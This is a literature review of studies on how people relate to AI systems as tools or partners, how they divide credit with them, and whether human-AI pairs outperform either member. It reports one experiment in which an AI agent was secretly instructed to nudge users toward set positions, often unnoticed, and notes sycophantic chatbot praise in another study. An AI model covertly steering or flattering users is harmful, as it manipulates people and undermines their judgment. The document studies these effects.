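A system's place in a conversation can matter as well as what people have heard about it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, put pairs of friends, colleagues or partners on a video call with Lisa, a talking AI agent with a cartoon face. The 18 pairs played consultants to a school and discussed its signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and a layout for the first school on Mars. Each pair used three arrangements:

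- **Roundtable.** Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak whenever there was a lull.
- **Peripheral.** Lisa sat outside the circle and could raise a hand, but someone had to invite it in before it could speak.
- **Breakout.** Lisa was absent from the main room, and each person could visit it alone in a private one.

One participant described Lisa, the AI system, as "kind of an equal peer" when it was at the table and "a background player" when it was on the periphery. Another thought of it as a "third coworker" when it was at the table and followed normal coworker norms. Discussions became more transactional in the breakout rooms, and people who preferred that arrangement liked being able to use Lisa "more as a tool".

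People's behaviour changed too. The researchers coded what each turn in the conversation did and compared how people talked to and about Lisa in the two arrangements. The roundtable differed from the breakout by 1.8 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. In the roundtable, pairs invited Lisa to speak, asked it for sanity checks even when they already agreed, and hesitated to interrupt it.

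Participants said they showed some of this courtesy because their human partner was watching, and that they would have been less polite to Lisa in private. "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans", one explained. Someone who saw only the transcript might mistake this courtesy for respect for the software.

Lisa's standing also had limits, since the two humans often ignored its objections once they agreed with each other. One participant summed up the attitude as "we're not gonna treat you like a person and, like, convince you". A human colleague who objects to a consensus can usually expect an answer, but the participants answered Lisa only when they felt like it.

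People in the breakout rooms rarely argued with Lisa and left if they disagreed, yet this was where its influence most often went unnoticed. The researchers had secretly instructed Lisa to nudge people toward a particular position in each discussion. When a participant asked whether cooking together could create kinship, Lisa praised the idea and added that students might trace a spice's journey around the world, a suggestion that supported its assigned position. Participants assigned strong preferences reported looking out for errors less in the breakout rooms than in the peripheral arrangement. So treating a system as a tool doesn't guarantee that people will be critical of it, and arguing with it in front of someone else may help them to be.

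The software was the same in all three arrangements, and participants rated Lisa about equally useful in each. This suggests that finding Lisa useful was not enough to make participants see it as a peer. But the arrangements also changed what Lisa could contribute. In the breakout rooms, it couldn't hear the main discussion, so it couldn't respond to most of what people had said. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they varied Lisa's presence and users' control over it together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The remarks about peers and tools come from interviews, and nobody measured how many of the 36 participants would have agreed with them.

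### Calling it a tool and talking to it like a colleague

Users often describe an AI system in ways that don't match how they talk to it. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers. Each participant used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise made-up interview transcripts and write two research questions. Participants also chose pictures that represented AI and discussed their experiences as a group, so Gulay and colleagues could compare what they said about AI with what they had typed.

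One participant compared AI to "a powerful calculator". Another compared it to a car and called it "just a glorified chatbot", but had typed "Excellent work!" to Claude. A third said that writing good prompts was a skill like riding a bike. In the chat, this researcher asked Perplexity, "What if I took a constructivist approach?", meaning one that studies how people construct meaning. The system suggested ways to frame constructivist research questions. The researcher then told it that its previous summary had been better and specified which points to focus on. The researcher had started by operating software, moved on to discussing theory with it, and then given it feedback much as a tutor might when marking an essay.

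Gulay and colleagues distinguish five ways in which the participants related to the systems:

- A **director** gives orders and keeps to the task.
- A **trainer** corrects the system and shapes its answers.
- A **partner** explores the problem with it.
- A **student** seeks guidance or accepts the system's reframing of the question.
- A **consumer** takes the answers with little involvement.

Seven participants acted mainly as directors and seven mainly as trainers, so most tried to stay in control. But people could shift within minutes from giving the AI orders to exploring with it to deferring to it. Gulay and colleagues call the gap between how people describe AI and how they interact with it "relational dissonance".

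It's less clear how much of this behaviour amounts to treating the system as a partner. Praise can be a practical way of telling a chatbot which kind of answer to keep producing. Several participants told the system that it was an experienced researcher, but people often do this to get better output, not because they believe it. Gulay and colleagues cite research showing that people follow social rules with computers without consciously believing that the computers are human-like. The question about constructivism is better evidence of partnership than praise is, because the researcher was asking for ideas that could change the analysis.

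Gulay and colleagues' conclusion that purely instrumental use of such systems is "untenable" in knowledge work is stronger than their results support, since the directors and consumers offered no praise or thanks. They count one participant's detailed instructions as a sign of something beyond tool use because a more predictable tool wouldn't need such boundaries, but people write detailed instructions for databases too. The workshops may also have encouraged the behaviour they were looking for. The recruitment poster gave the workshops' focus as "Human-AI Relational Dynamics", the participants looked at one another's screens, and the task instructions were to work "in partnership with your AI". Gulay and colleagues acknowledge that all three may have had an effect.

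The way the systems talked probably contributed to users treating them as partners. When one researcher challenged ChatGPT's analysis, it replied, "You're absolutely right to challenge that". It answered a later correction with "Excellent observation!" and wrote that it was glad when the researcher liked an idea. Replies like these could easily make a user feel that the two were making progress together, but a sycophantic system would write the same things whether or not the corrections were right.

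Measuring how much such replies matter would require varying them while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues review earlier experiments that did roughly this, and report that people generally attributed more human-like capacities to systems that were polite or looked human. Much of that research used robots, hypothetical systems or chatbots built for the experiment, so its findings may not apply to a system that somebody uses every day.

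### Self-reports and usage records

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reported interviews with 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 did creative work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, conducted the 10-to-15-minute interviews. Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (collaborating with them on a task) and 35% as automation (performing the task directly). In an earlier analysis of how people actually use Claude, Anthropic classed 47% of tasks as augmentation and 49% as automation.

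Anthropic lists several possible explanations for why interviewees reported more collaboration with AI than Claude's chat records show. People may exaggerate how much they collaborate. The interviewees may also have differed from typical Claude users or used other companies' systems for some tasks, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records don't show.

Another, simpler explanation is that one figure counts people and the other counts tasks. Suppose three people each bring ten tasks to an AI system. Two of them collaborate with it on six tasks and hand over four, and the third collaborates on two and hands over eight. Two of the three, or 67%, can truthfully say that they mainly collaborate with AI, but only 14 of the 30 tasks, or 47%, were collaborative.

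Participants in Gulay and colleagues' workshops said they were using a tool but behaved more sociably than that description suggests. Anthropic's participants may have done the opposite, saying they were collaborating when they were mostly delegating. Both descriptions may protect the speaker's standing, since "It's only a tool" and "it only helps me" each leave the human in charge. In the general workforce sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their output, but one artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". This explanation is speculative, but it is a reason not to take either description at face value.

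Anthropic also sells Claude, and it benefits if people think of Claude as something they work with rather than something that replaces them. It recruited the participants through crowdworking platforms, which may attract people who are more positive about AI or more experienced with it. All of them knew that an AI system was interviewing them about AI. Most were Western, and attitudes elsewhere may differ. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues that found users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe regardless of the stakes. Anthropic discloses most of these limits and has published the transcripts, so other researchers can check its reading of them.

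### Whether users can check the work

The scientists in Anthropic's sample mostly wanted a partner and didn't think they had one. Some 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and one wished for a system that could "feel like a valuable research partner" and contribute something new. But trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, and scientists mainly used AI to review literature, write code and draft text. A mathematician said checking the output took about as long as doing the work. The systems' performance kept these scientists from treating them as partners, as one would expect if users judge whether an AI is a partner by its abilities.

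*Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (Yang and Ma, 2025) is an earlier account of the interviews behind Yang and Ma's typology. It also connects the relationship to the task, the kind of trust, how people assess the output and their own standing as knowers. The five types are instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration, authority displacement and epistemic abstention. The chemist's unit conversion would presumably be instrumental reliance, because she could easily check it. The copper diagnosis looks more like authority displacement, because she can't check it. The argument about the oxidant looks more like co-agency collaboration, because she can judge the replies. Refusing to use AI for a conclusion she had to defend herself might be abstention. This would explain why one person can have several relationships with the same software. But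 the evidence comes from what people said in interviews, and Yang and Ma did not test whether giving someone a better way to check the output would change the relationship.

All these interviews date from 2025 or earlier, when the scientists Anthropic interviewed reported that AI often couldn't handle core tasks such as generating hypotheses. By June 2026, GPT-5.4 had proposed the mild oxidant that raised yields in OpenAI's chemistry project. Later studies give some idea of whether researchers' attitudes have changed to reflect such advances, though none repeated Anthropic's questions.

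*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI in the early stages of a project. Eleven said they had to keep re-establishing trust by verifying the output, and participants tended to reserve AI for low-stakes tasks. Some distrusted the system, so they questioned it about its reasoning and compared its claims with established facts, as a good collaborator would with a colleague's argument. Seven lost confidence when the system's ideas or summaries were too broad, even if they were accurate. These researchers wanted depth as well as accuracy, though accuracy may be enough for a tool.

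In a pilot for *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers surveyed 400 scientists about hypotheses that AI had developed from the scientists' own papers, and 241 were satisfied or at least content with the ideas. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews how much they trusted its summaries without further checking. About 35% reported high trust, 35% were neutral and 30% reported low trust. These results suggest that many people now find AI's contributions acceptable, but people can also be content with ideas from a random generator, so acceptance alone doesn't show that they treat AI as a partner.

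Heavy use alone doesn't seem to lead users to treat an AI system as a partner. In *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (2026), the academics who were most positive about AI used it throughout their research, teaching and professional work, but still presented it as a general-purpose tool.

Better performance might not persuade everyone to treat an AI system as a partner, because some people have other reasons to refuse. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) found that researchers who analyse interviews and similar material were open to AI as an assistant for repetitive work such as initial coding, which means labelling passages by theme. Distrust held them back, but so did concern about ownership of the analysis. Researchers who regard interpretation as their own work have more to lose as AI gets better at it.

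### Relying on a source one trusts less

People can also rely heavily on a system that they neither trust nor regard as a partner. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one by a human and one by an AI system. Some explanations were wrong, and the researchers sometimes hid or swapped the author labels.

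The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, because teaching assistants know the subject and where students struggle. But the students avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI far more, even though they thought it tended to make things up and was bad at mathematics. One student said they could check the AI's answers privately "without anyone judging me". Another said AI was the only option at two in the morning.

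Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on judgments of competence, while reliance depends on social factors such as anonymity and access, so the two may operate independently. Eight students are too few to establish that, and the evidence of their reliance on AI comes from their own accounts, not records of use. Some of that reliance may also be reasonable, because a student who can easily check answers can benefit from a source that is often wrong, much as people consult a friend who has two good ideas out of ten. Still, the study gives a reason not to measure partnership by how often someone uses a system.

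The students' embarrassment also suggests an advantage for collaboration. The chemist may hesitate to tell her supervisor that his hypothesis is silly, but she risks nothing by saying it to an AI system. She may argue more freely with the system because she doesn't regard it as a colleague whose opinion of her matters. Johnson and colleagues' participants lost some of that freedom when another person was listening.

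### Conditions and the evidence for them

The table labels each condition by the strongest support it has in these studies. "Proposed" means that someone has suggested the condition, or that it follows from an account of collaboration, but none of the studies tested it.

| Condition | Likely effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People hear the system described as a companion | They credit it with more cognitive and emotional capacities, but don't rely on it more | Experiment (Chen and colleagues) |
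| The system is polite or looks human | They credit it with more human-like capacities | Experiment, often with robots or purpose-built chatbots |
| The system has a place in a group discussion | People include it and argue with it more | Experiment (Johnson and colleagues) |
| The system has a seat at the table | Some people regard it as a peer | Interview (Johnson and colleagues) |
| Other people are watching | Users treat the system more politely | Interview (Johnson and colleagues) |
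| Users can check the output without redoing the work | They are more willing to use it in core research | Interview (Anthropic) |
| Users regard the task as their own to interpret | They prefer an assistant to a collaborator | Interview (*Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*) |
| Help is private and always available | They rely on the system more, without trusting it more | Interview (Pal and colleagues) |
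| The system adapts its replies to the user's comments | Users drift from giving orders to discussing | Proposed, from chat records (Gulay and colleagues) |
| The user works with the system for months on a project of her own | The relationship becomes more complex | Proposed (Gulay and colleagues) |
| The system concedes to sound objections and resists empty ones | Users treat it as a partner because it argues well | Proposed |

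## How people divide credit between humans and AI systems

When the chemist writes up her result, she has to decide whether to name the AI system that argued with her about the oxidant, and in what role. Suppose she gives it less credit than she would give a colleague who had made the same points. She might be prejudiced against machines, or she might be right to give it less because the system lacks something that credit requires.

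### Equal contributions, unequal credit

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Each imagined writing a research paper, a health advice article or technical documentation. About half imagined working with an AI system and the rest with a colleague, but the descriptions of the partner's help were otherwise the same. For each of 17 contributions, participants divided credit on a seven-point scale, which the researchers scored from −3 (the participant as sole author) to +3 (the partner as sole author), with acknowledgment, secondary authorship and equal authorship in between.

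| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Contributed new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Wrote the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

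The AI partner got reliably less credit than a human colleague for 11 of the 17 contributions. Both got more credit for changing the content than for polishing the form, and more for writing more. Initiative mattered mainly for the AI, which got more credit for writing the whole text unasked than on request. Being asked made no reliable difference to a colleague's credit.

Participants gave several reasons for their ratings. One said that work a spell checker can do isn't really a contribution. Some considered how much effort a human had put in, but nobody mentioned the effort of an AI. Another gave the user more credit because choosing a model and writing prompts take work. Others mentioned responsibility, and one asked how a reader with a question would contact an AI. One thought the point of attribution was to determine who gets paid, and that an AI, like a typewriter, doesn't get paid.

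If prompting is real work, then someone who used an AI did more than someone who worked with a colleague, so the contributions weren't equal. Effort is a weaker reason, since a chemist who sees the answer at once deserves as much credit as one who needed a month. But effort does matter for thanks, because acknowledging a colleague who gave up an evening to correct commas returns a favour, and no favour is owed to software. That would explain why spelling and grammar produced the largest gap relative to the spread of answers.

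A concern about responsibility explains the ratings less well. Authors have more to answer for when they contribute new ideas than when they fix punctuation, so the gap in credit should be larger for new ideas. That gap was small and unreliable, although with fewer than 80 people in each group, He and colleagues could have missed a modest one. When the AI wrote the whole text unasked, participants gave it slightly more credit than they gave a colleague, but this difference was also unreliable. Neither prejudice nor a concern about responsibility predicts that result. The instrument view fits it better, because an AI that acts unasked isn't being used as a means to someone's end.

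A more precise test would change one thing at a time. In one version, the human partner might have spent only two minutes on the text. In another, the human might no longer be reachable, and in a third, the AI's maker might have promised to pay for any errors. If people still gave the AI less credit, prejudice would be the more likely explanation.

### Where the missing credit goes

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues asked 602 people to judge a human author who had received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, either from a person or from an AI system. The more help the author had received, the less participants regarded them as the novel's author and creator, whether the help came from a person or an AI. But participants gave an AI helper less authorship, creatorship and responsibility than a human who had helped to the same degree. They also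 thought it more important to disclose help from a human than help from an AI.

The two studies can both be right, because they asked different questions. Suppose everyone thinks that a novelist who had a lot of help deserves 6 points of credit, whoever helped, and that a human helper deserves 4 points and an AI helper 2. Formosa et al. asked about the author and the helper separately, so they would record 6 for the novelist in both cases. He et al. asked participants to compare the two on a single scale. The novelist has 60% of the points when the helper is human (6 out of 10) and 75% when it is an AI (6 out of 8), so the same opinions would look like a shift of credit to the writer. Only He et al. asked participants about their own writing, which may also have made them more generous to the writer.

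In this example, two points go to nobody. People who divide credit this way are judging that part of the novel has no author, not giving the machine's share to the user. That judgment is odd if credit measures contribution, because something produced those passages. It makes more sense if only those who can be held responsible for a text can earn credit for it.

Opinions about computer authorship may not change quickly as systems improve. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an international survey on the subject that Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen ran in 2017–18 and again in 2024–25. They found only minor change, although language models had improved enormously between the two surveys.

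### Signing a text someone else wrote

People can also name themselves as authors without feeling that they are. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used the language model GPT-3 to write postcards. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the generated text, but they refrained from publicly declaring the AI as its author. Tailoring the model to their own writing style didn't change this, though they felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. Yet He and colleagues report that 43.3% of participants in one study and 61.5% in the other thought naming the AI should be compulsory.

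Signing an AI-written postcard without crediting the AI differs from doing the same with an essay or a grant application, where it might amount to taking credit for someone else's work. The name on a postcard tells the reader who is sending the greeting. Similarly, someone who signs a birthday card with a printed verse isn't claiming to have written the verse. The participants treated what they took to be human ghostwriters in much the same way and gave similar justifications, so leaving out the ghostwriter is an old habit that isn't specific to AI. The mismatch between whose text it was and whose name went on it was even larger for human ghostwriters, because participants were more willing to regard them as the text's owners.

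### Remembering who had the idea

Giving credit honestly still requires remembering who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested 184 people. Each participant wrote down five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They thought of the ideas alone for half the problems and copied them from a chatbot for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with or without the chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI support.

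| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own, so they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, only slightly lower than the 85 when they had done everything alone. People also made the opposite mistake about a third of the time when the chatbot had worded their idea, wrongly crediting it with contributing to the idea itself.

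The worst condition is an ordinary way of working in science, where the system proposes a hypothesis and the chemist writes it up. She would probably remember better than these participants, because an hour's argument about an oxidant is more memorable than three keywords about plastic. The participants also saw only the sentences when they were tested, not the original ideas, and had no chat history to consult. Still, if she decides from memory whom to thank, she may in good faith leave out the system that produced the idea.

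### Tracing credit through a conversation

A record of the conversation would help her, provided she could tell from it who had shaped the work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program for this called CoTrace. It uses language models to analyse a conversation in four steps:

1. It identifies what the conversation should produce, such as a travel plan, and splits every message into single actions. An action counts as *shaping* if it proposes a goal, idea or constraint, and as *executing* if it carries one out.
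2. It lists the requirements, which are conditions the result must meet and that a reader could check with a yes or no.
3. It scores the influence of each action on each requirement. Stating a requirement for the first time scores 5. Leading the other party to state one, for example by asking a question, scores from 1 to 3.
4. It adds up the scores for each party.

In symbols, the contribution of party p to requirement r in role ρ (shaping or executing) is

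M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where I(a → r) is the influence of action a on the requirement, and the sum covers all of p's actions in that role.

Suppose the chemist asks for a plan to find out why her reaction fails, and says it must use no more than 24 reactions. The system drafts a plan and asks whether the solvent might be damp. She replies that they must dry all the solvent first. The system rewrites the plan and adds that at least one reaction must leave out the copper. The scores for indirect influence are a matter of judgment, but the shaping scores might look like this:

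| Requirement | Chemist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| At most 24 reactions | 5 (states it) | 0 |
| Dry all the solvent | 5 (states it) | 3 (asks about damp) |
| At least one reaction without copper | 2 (asks why the reaction fails) | 5 (states it) |
| Total | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |

The system also did all the execution, since it wrote both drafts. A reader who saw only the finished plan might give the system all the credit, while one who considered only who stated each requirement would give the chemist two thirds.

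CoTrace may give a system less credit when its wording is tentative, because only binding conditions count as requirements. If the system had written that she *could* leave out the copper in one reaction, and she had replied that they *must*, CoTrace might have recorded the requirement as hers. With 3 points for the system's suggestion, her share would have risen to 74% (17 points to 6), although the idea came from the system.

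Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did nearly all the executing but made only 11–26% of the shaping contribution, depending on the task. They rarely set the overall goal and contributed more to the details. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. The models identified in the logs are GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini models no later than 2.5, so current systems may well do more of the shaping. The share also depends on the user. In simulated conversations, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions.

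Seeing a CoTrace analysis can change how people judge their own contribution. After ten people planned a trip with a language model and looked at the CoTrace results, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may have come from anchoring on the numbers participants saw.

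People can agree on how someone used AI and still disagree about how much credit that person deserves. Two graduate students playing the role of teaching assistants used CoTrace to review a student's use of AI in an assignment. They saw broadly the same pattern of use, but one changed the student's original mark of 100 to 0, while the other left it unchanged.

### Credit for making a difference

Perhaps the two markers disagreed about what credit is for. On the contribution account, credit records who or what made a difference to the result. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, develop a version of it that they call collective-centred creation. They think it is misleading to ask who *the* creator of a generated work is, because a collective creates it. The members can include the user, the artists and writers whose work went into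 the training data, and sometimes the AI system itself. Each deserves credit to a degree, which depends on features such as these:

- **Relevance and non-redundancy.** Would the result have been different without the contribution? Someone who only hands a painter her brushes scores low, because she could pick them up herself.
- **Control.** Could the contributor have steered the result? A user who types "cat on a mat" and is happy with any picture has little control. Control in this sense doesn't require intentions, so a machine can have it.
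- **Originality.** Was the contribution new, and particular to this contributor?

By these standards, the system deserves almost no credit for converting the chemist's units, because she would have got the same figure on paper. It deserves a real share of the credit for pointing out that the dried batch also failed, if she would otherwise have kept blaming moisture. The chemist deserves credit for her objection about the solvent.

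Non-redundancy is the hardest of these to apply, because whether a contribution was redundant depends on how finely one describes the result. Without Darwin there would be no *On the Origin of Species*, but biologists would still have had the theory of natural selection from Wallace, and Darwin still gets credit for the theory. Similarly, the system that suggested the oxidant may deserve credit even if three rival systems would have suggested the same one. Khosrowi and colleagues accept that such counterfactuals are hard to settle, but point out that courts often have to settle similar ones.

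### Credit for standing behind the work

The accountability account defines an author as someone who takes responsibility for the work, whoever supplied its parts. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, deny that ChatGPT is an author because it can't assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and can't take responsibility for its texts. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, also treats authorship as a position of accountability, and gives much more weight to whether a person's reasons shaped how the work developed than to how much the person did by hand. On this view, the chemist could be the author of a paper even if the system typed every sentence, while someone who wrote a hundred prompts and picked the nicest result might not be the author of that result.

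Standing behind a work takes more than putting one's name on it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes a peer reviewer who submits objections that a model wrote, without being able to evaluate or defend them. Ye calls the result an "unowned judgment". The same objections would be the reviewer's own if the reviewer had assessed them, agreed with them and could defend them, even though a model wrote them. A record of the reviewer's conversation with the model can't show which of these happened.

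In *AI Authorship*, Levy (2024) rejects the premise that authorship requires responsibility. *Silicone Coauthors* gives examples that fit the premise poorly: people recognise authors who are anonymous, dead or too young to be legally responsible, and a member of a large consortium may be unable to take meaningful responsibility for its paper. Many of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example may have been in that position.

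These cases show that an author needn't be within reach of blame or punishment, but they are weaker evidence that an author needn't be answerable. The anonymous dissident can defend what she wrote, even if nobody knows how to reach her, and the dead author once could. The physicists are a harder case, though each could presumably defend some part of the paper. If answerability is what matters, an AI system that could really defend its claims and withdraw them when they failed would be a candidate for authorship, even though nobody could sue it.

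Giving an AI less credit than a human for the same idea is therefore a mistake on the contribution account and may be correct on the accountability account. They come apart in other cases too:

| Case | Credit for contribution | Credit for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The system corrects the chemist's grammar | Nearly all hers | Hers |
| The system proposes the oxidant, and she tests it and can defend the result | Shared | Hers |
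| She publishes the system's diagnosis but can't explain it | Mostly the system's | Nobody's, though she will get the blame |
| The system does the whole project, and she checks it and vouches for it | Mostly the system's | Hers |

A list of authors has to both give credit and show who is accountable, and journals' formal rules mostly put accountability first. He et al. propose a separate statement of what the AI did, how much of the work it produced, whether it acted unprompted and whether a person reviewed the result. The chemist's paper could then credit the system with the oxidant and still name her as the only author.

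Such a statement is useful only if people fill it in honestly, and they may have reason not to. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were often reluctant to tell their colleagues, who might have thought them lazy or careless. A chemist who expected the same reaction might play down the system's part even if she remembered it perfectly.

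## Whether a human and an AI system together do better than either alone

A statement of who did what can record an AI system's contribution, but it doesn't show whether working together improved the result. Suppose the chemist and her system explained a hundred failed reactions, and the pair got no more right than the better of the two would have alone. There would seem to be little point in calling the pair a knower in its own right, since anyone who wanted the truth could ask the better member.

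A human and an AI system could do better together than either does alone without collaborating. The average of the readings from two equally good bathroom scales is usually closer to the true weight than either reading, even though the scales aren't working together. Collaboration also doesn't guarantee better results, because two colleagues can persuade each other of something false.

### How a pair can beat its better member

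Complementarity is the case in which a human and an AI system together outperform the better of the two alone. Some researchers call it synergy. As a number, it is

complementarity = P(pair) − max(P(human), P(AI)),

where P is a measure of performance, such as the percentage of right answers. It differs from augmentation, P(pair) − P(human), which measures only how much the AI helps the human.

Suppose 100 reactions have failed, and the chemist has to decide for each one whether copper was the cause. Working alone, she gets 80 right and the system gets 85 right. Together they get 83 right. Augmentation is +3 because the pair does better than she does alone, and complementarity is −2 because the pair does worse than the system alone.

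Whether the pair could have passed 85 depends partly on how far their errors overlap. Both columns below fit the same individual scores:

| | Errors mostly separate | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 78 |
| Only the chemist right | 12 | 2 |
| Only the AI system right | 17 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 13 |
| Highest score from choosing between their answers | 97 | 87 |

The pair's score also depends on how well she chooses when to overrule the system. Suppose their errors are mostly separate, and she overrules it in 10 of the 29 cases where they disagree. If she is right in 4 of the 10, the pair gains 4 correct answers and loses 6, scoring 85 + 4 − 6 = 83. If she is right in 7, the pair scores 85 + 7 − 3 = 89. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is more accurate than the human,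 and the pair accepts every answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI exactly when the human's overrulings are right more often than wrong.

Choosing well between a person's answer and a model's is difficult. In one test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two AI models scored 49% and 53%, and people scored 45–50%, depending on what AI assistance they had. Rules that sent each case to either a model or a person did no better than the model alone. Picking the correct answer whenever either the person or the model had it would have scored 66% with one model and 70% with the other. Part of that gap may be luck, since a person and a model that are both guessing will sometimes be right on different questions.

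A human and an AI system that talk can do more than choose between their separate answers. The chemist and her system ended their argument with a hypothesis that neither had at the start, so a conversation might also lead to the right answer in some cases that both would get wrong alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

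| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, when the task was creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain in content creation rests on only 34 effect sizes and wasn't reliably different from zero, although it was reliably better than the result for decision tasks.

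Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. Another, simpler reason may be that the human had the final say in over 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps her own answers will end up near her own score, which is higher than the AI's for birds but lower for hotel reviews.

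Records of disagreements between doctors and AI fit the simpler reason. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then decided. The pair beat both members in three. In one of these, on spinal X-rays, the doctors scored 79%, the AI 78% and the pair 88%. In the other four studies the AI was the better party and the pair fell short of it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts indicate that the doctors in those four studies stuck to their own diagnosis in 68–87% of disagreements, and were right in only 39–49% of the cases where they did so. They corrected the AI often enough, but they did it badly. (The AI in most of the seven studies was simulated.)

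The meta-analysis is limited as evidence about current systems because the models it covers were weak. Margondai and colleagues point out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly used systems that sort items into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23. Perhaps more importantly, a system such as a bird classifier can't answer an objection, so most of these experiments tested whether people can use advice rather than whether they can inquire together with an AI. The analysis also left out tasks that one party can't do alone, which would exclude much of the chemist's work.

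### Experiments with language models

The same team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a set of AI agents that find new experiments, extract their results and update the averages. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

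So weak models can't fully explain the losses. Better models may even make complementarity harder to achieve, since they raise the score the pair has to beat. Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The agents may have made mistakes when selecting papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

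Some recent experiments did find that people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than whichever did better alone, people or the model. The people working alone, the model working alone and the two together all had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm.

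*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives stronger evidence that conversation itself can help. It analyses the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with one of two models. Alone, the people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. Pairs with either model did better than the better member alone.

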